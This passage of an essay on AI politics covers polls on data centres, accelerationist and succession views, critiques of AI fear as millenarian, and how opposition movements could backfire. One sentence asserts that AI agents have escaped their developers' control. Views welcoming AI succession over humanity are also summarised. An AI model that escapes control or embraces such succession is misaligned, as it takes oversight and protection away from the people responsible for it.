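Local opinion also seems to have hardened against data centres. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. Fourteen months later, towns began voting data centres down by three to one.

It is much less clear what happens to this support when politicians describe AI as a race with China. In the Gallup survey, about four in five people also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. More than half must therefore want both safety rules and American leadership. They may see no conflict between the two, or they may not have had to choose.

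No good experiment seems to have shown how China's position affects public support for limits on AI. Researchers would need to ask random groups of people about the same proposed limit, telling one group that China had agreed to it, another that China had refused, and a third nothing about China. If support collapsed only when China refused, a movement could keep its voters by demanding a treaty. If support collapsed at any mention of China, nationalist politicians could defeat the movement fairly easily.

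### People who want AI sooner

Accelerationists, who are few but rich, want fewer restrictions on AI and faster progress. Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, calls AI development "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children", as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports. In 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

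The best argument from supporters of rapid AI development is that delay would lead to preventable deaths. If safe, advanced AI would halve the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But with about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. The dispute is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is and whether researchers would use the extra year to make it safer.

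A smaller group would welcome AI as humanity's successor. In his book *Robot*, the computer scientist Hans Moravec called future machines "our artificial progeny" and expected them to outgrow people, some of whom might be destroyed for their raw materials. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Someone who welcomes this succession has little reason to prevent a loss of control. Their view is too unpopular to win a referendum, but a few people who hold it in senior positions at a leading laboratory could make that laboratory less careful.

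Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the surveillance-software company Palantir, opposes AI's critics for a different reason. According to *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he warns that stories of existential threats prepare the way for a global tyranny, which he compares to the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. One of his candidates for the Antichrist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training large AI models.

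The worry has some basis. A worldwide ban would need inspectors and a credible threat of force, and frightened people do give governments emergency powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered whether preventing catastrophe from future technologies might require constant surveillance of everyone. But inspectors could monitor the huge data centres that train the largest models without watching the whole population. Thiel's remedy also seems at least as likely to produce tyranny. According to Lindsay, he would hold back the Antichrist with AI-enabled surveillance states and military competition.

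### Whether fear of AI is millenarian

Several critics argue that both sides of this dispute have reinvented religion. Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents their paper on how these ideas made AGI a goal. In a Truthdig article, Torres describes a "new, secular religion" whose followers hope that technology will bring immortality and a vast civilization among the stars. On this account, accelerationists and people who fear extinction disagree mainly about whether AGI will save humanity or destroy it.

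In *The AI Apocalypse* (Social Science Research Council, 2026), Thelot finds the six stages of a millenarian prophecy in writing about AI: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, troubles follow, humanity nearly perishes, a saviour intervenes, and paradise begins. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves the alignment problem. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

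That conclusion does not follow, because a story's resemblance to a prophecy may help explain why people believe it but does not show whether it is true. One of Thelot's own examples is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Thelot also notes that people have predicted the end of the world more than 200 times. Those failures are a reason to distrust predictions made without evidence, but they are weaker evidence against all such warnings, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

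The six stages also combine the beliefs of different people. The promise of immortality comes mostly from optimists such as Ray Kurzweil, and the prediction of extinction from pessimists. Many people who fear AI don't expect a paradise. CenSAMM's *Technological Millenarianism* uses an even broader definition, which covers any belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. Almost anyone who takes transformative AI seriously could count as a millenarian under that definition.

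In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats separate beliefs as a package, when someone can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonize space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it whatever their philosophy. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so a person can reject the supposed religion and still want the same policy.

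O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that company leaders warn of a godlike machine as a strategy for power, because the warnings make the machine seem inevitable and the leaders indispensable, and distract from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Lindsay suspects AI companies of favouring safety regulation because it would hinder smaller competitors. These explanations describe some companies' marketing well, but they fit OpenAI's and Google's lobbying against state AI laws less well and don't explain why employees resign from well-paid jobs to repeat the warning.

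Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including some that defined dangerous AI by its supposed consciousness. However, they searched two databases of established journals in September 2024, and much AI safety research first appears elsewhere. Their review shows that this academic literature was weak, but not that the danger is small. More recent evidence includes incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In November 2025, Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Another year of rapid progress has made that estimate much harder to defend.

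James Hughes makes better use of the comparison with religion in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He identifies four biases that often accompany millennial beliefs: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and a conviction that one person or group has a unique mission to save the world. None of these proves a belief wrong, and Hughes calls the fear of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

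Hughes's list of millenarian biases applies to all sides. An accelerationist who says nobody can stop AI is a fatalist, and so is a pessimist who thinks everyone is already doomed. A company that says it must build a dangerous technology first because only it can be trusted shows a messianic tendency. Hughes also warns that people with these biases tend to undervalue ordinary politics. By that measure, the Harwood residents who drafted an amendment and knocked on doors are among the least millenarian people in the debate.

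Apocalyptic fear can be useful. Many people expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Some bought guns and stored food, but governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing or replacing old systems, and little went wrong. Hughes thinks the fear helped produce this work, though he accepts that it may have cost more than necessary. However, engineers knew exactly what to repair, and nobody has a comparable list of repairs for superintelligence.

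### How opposition could backfire

Opposition to AI still crosses party lines in the United States. Fortune noted in 2025 that the Republican senator Josh Hawley shared many of the left's concerns about data centres. But the issue could become partisan. After protests in September 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) told a conservative audience that the panic was artificial. Reagan similarly claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were behind the nuclear freeze movement. If voters come to see caution about AI as a left-wing cause, each new government could reverse the limits set by the previous one.

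Violence would help the movement's opponents. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s won votes for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably helped Richard Nixon win in 1968. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after someone who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. The group said it remained committed to non-violence. Hughes warns that attacks become more likely when people assign particular scientists or companies a special role in the disaster they expect. The American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who believed that technology was destroying human freedom, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995.

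Crude bans on data centres may fail to prevent the harm they target. A city that bans every data centre also excludes those that store hospital records or run websites, and companies can still train their AI models elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity, developers built many across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. American companies are already planning very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. If local opposition pushes more of them there, AI may advance almost as fast, but under governments accountable to fewer people.

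A similar problem arises between rival powers. In one example from the race model by Abraham and colleagues, two hostile countries each gained 2 from accelerating and lost 1.5 from the added danger, so both raced. The model can be extended by assuming that protests in both countries impose a political penalty on acceleration. A penalty of just over 0.5 would be enough for both to hold back, provided that each trusted the other to do so. If only one country had protests, the same penalty would not prevent the race. The rival would accelerate anyway, and the country with protests would follow, because the danger would already exist and catching up would still be worth 2, more than the penalty. A penalty above 2 would stop that country, but the rival would continue alone.

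China does not allow independent national movements of this kind. Local protests there sometimes succeed, as in 2016, when the city of Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel plant after several days of demonstrations. Chinese citizens might be able to stop a data centre near their homes, but they could not campaign openly for a national ban on superintelligence. Movements in democracies would have to persuade their governments to seek limits that Beijing would also accept, and to check that both sides kept them.
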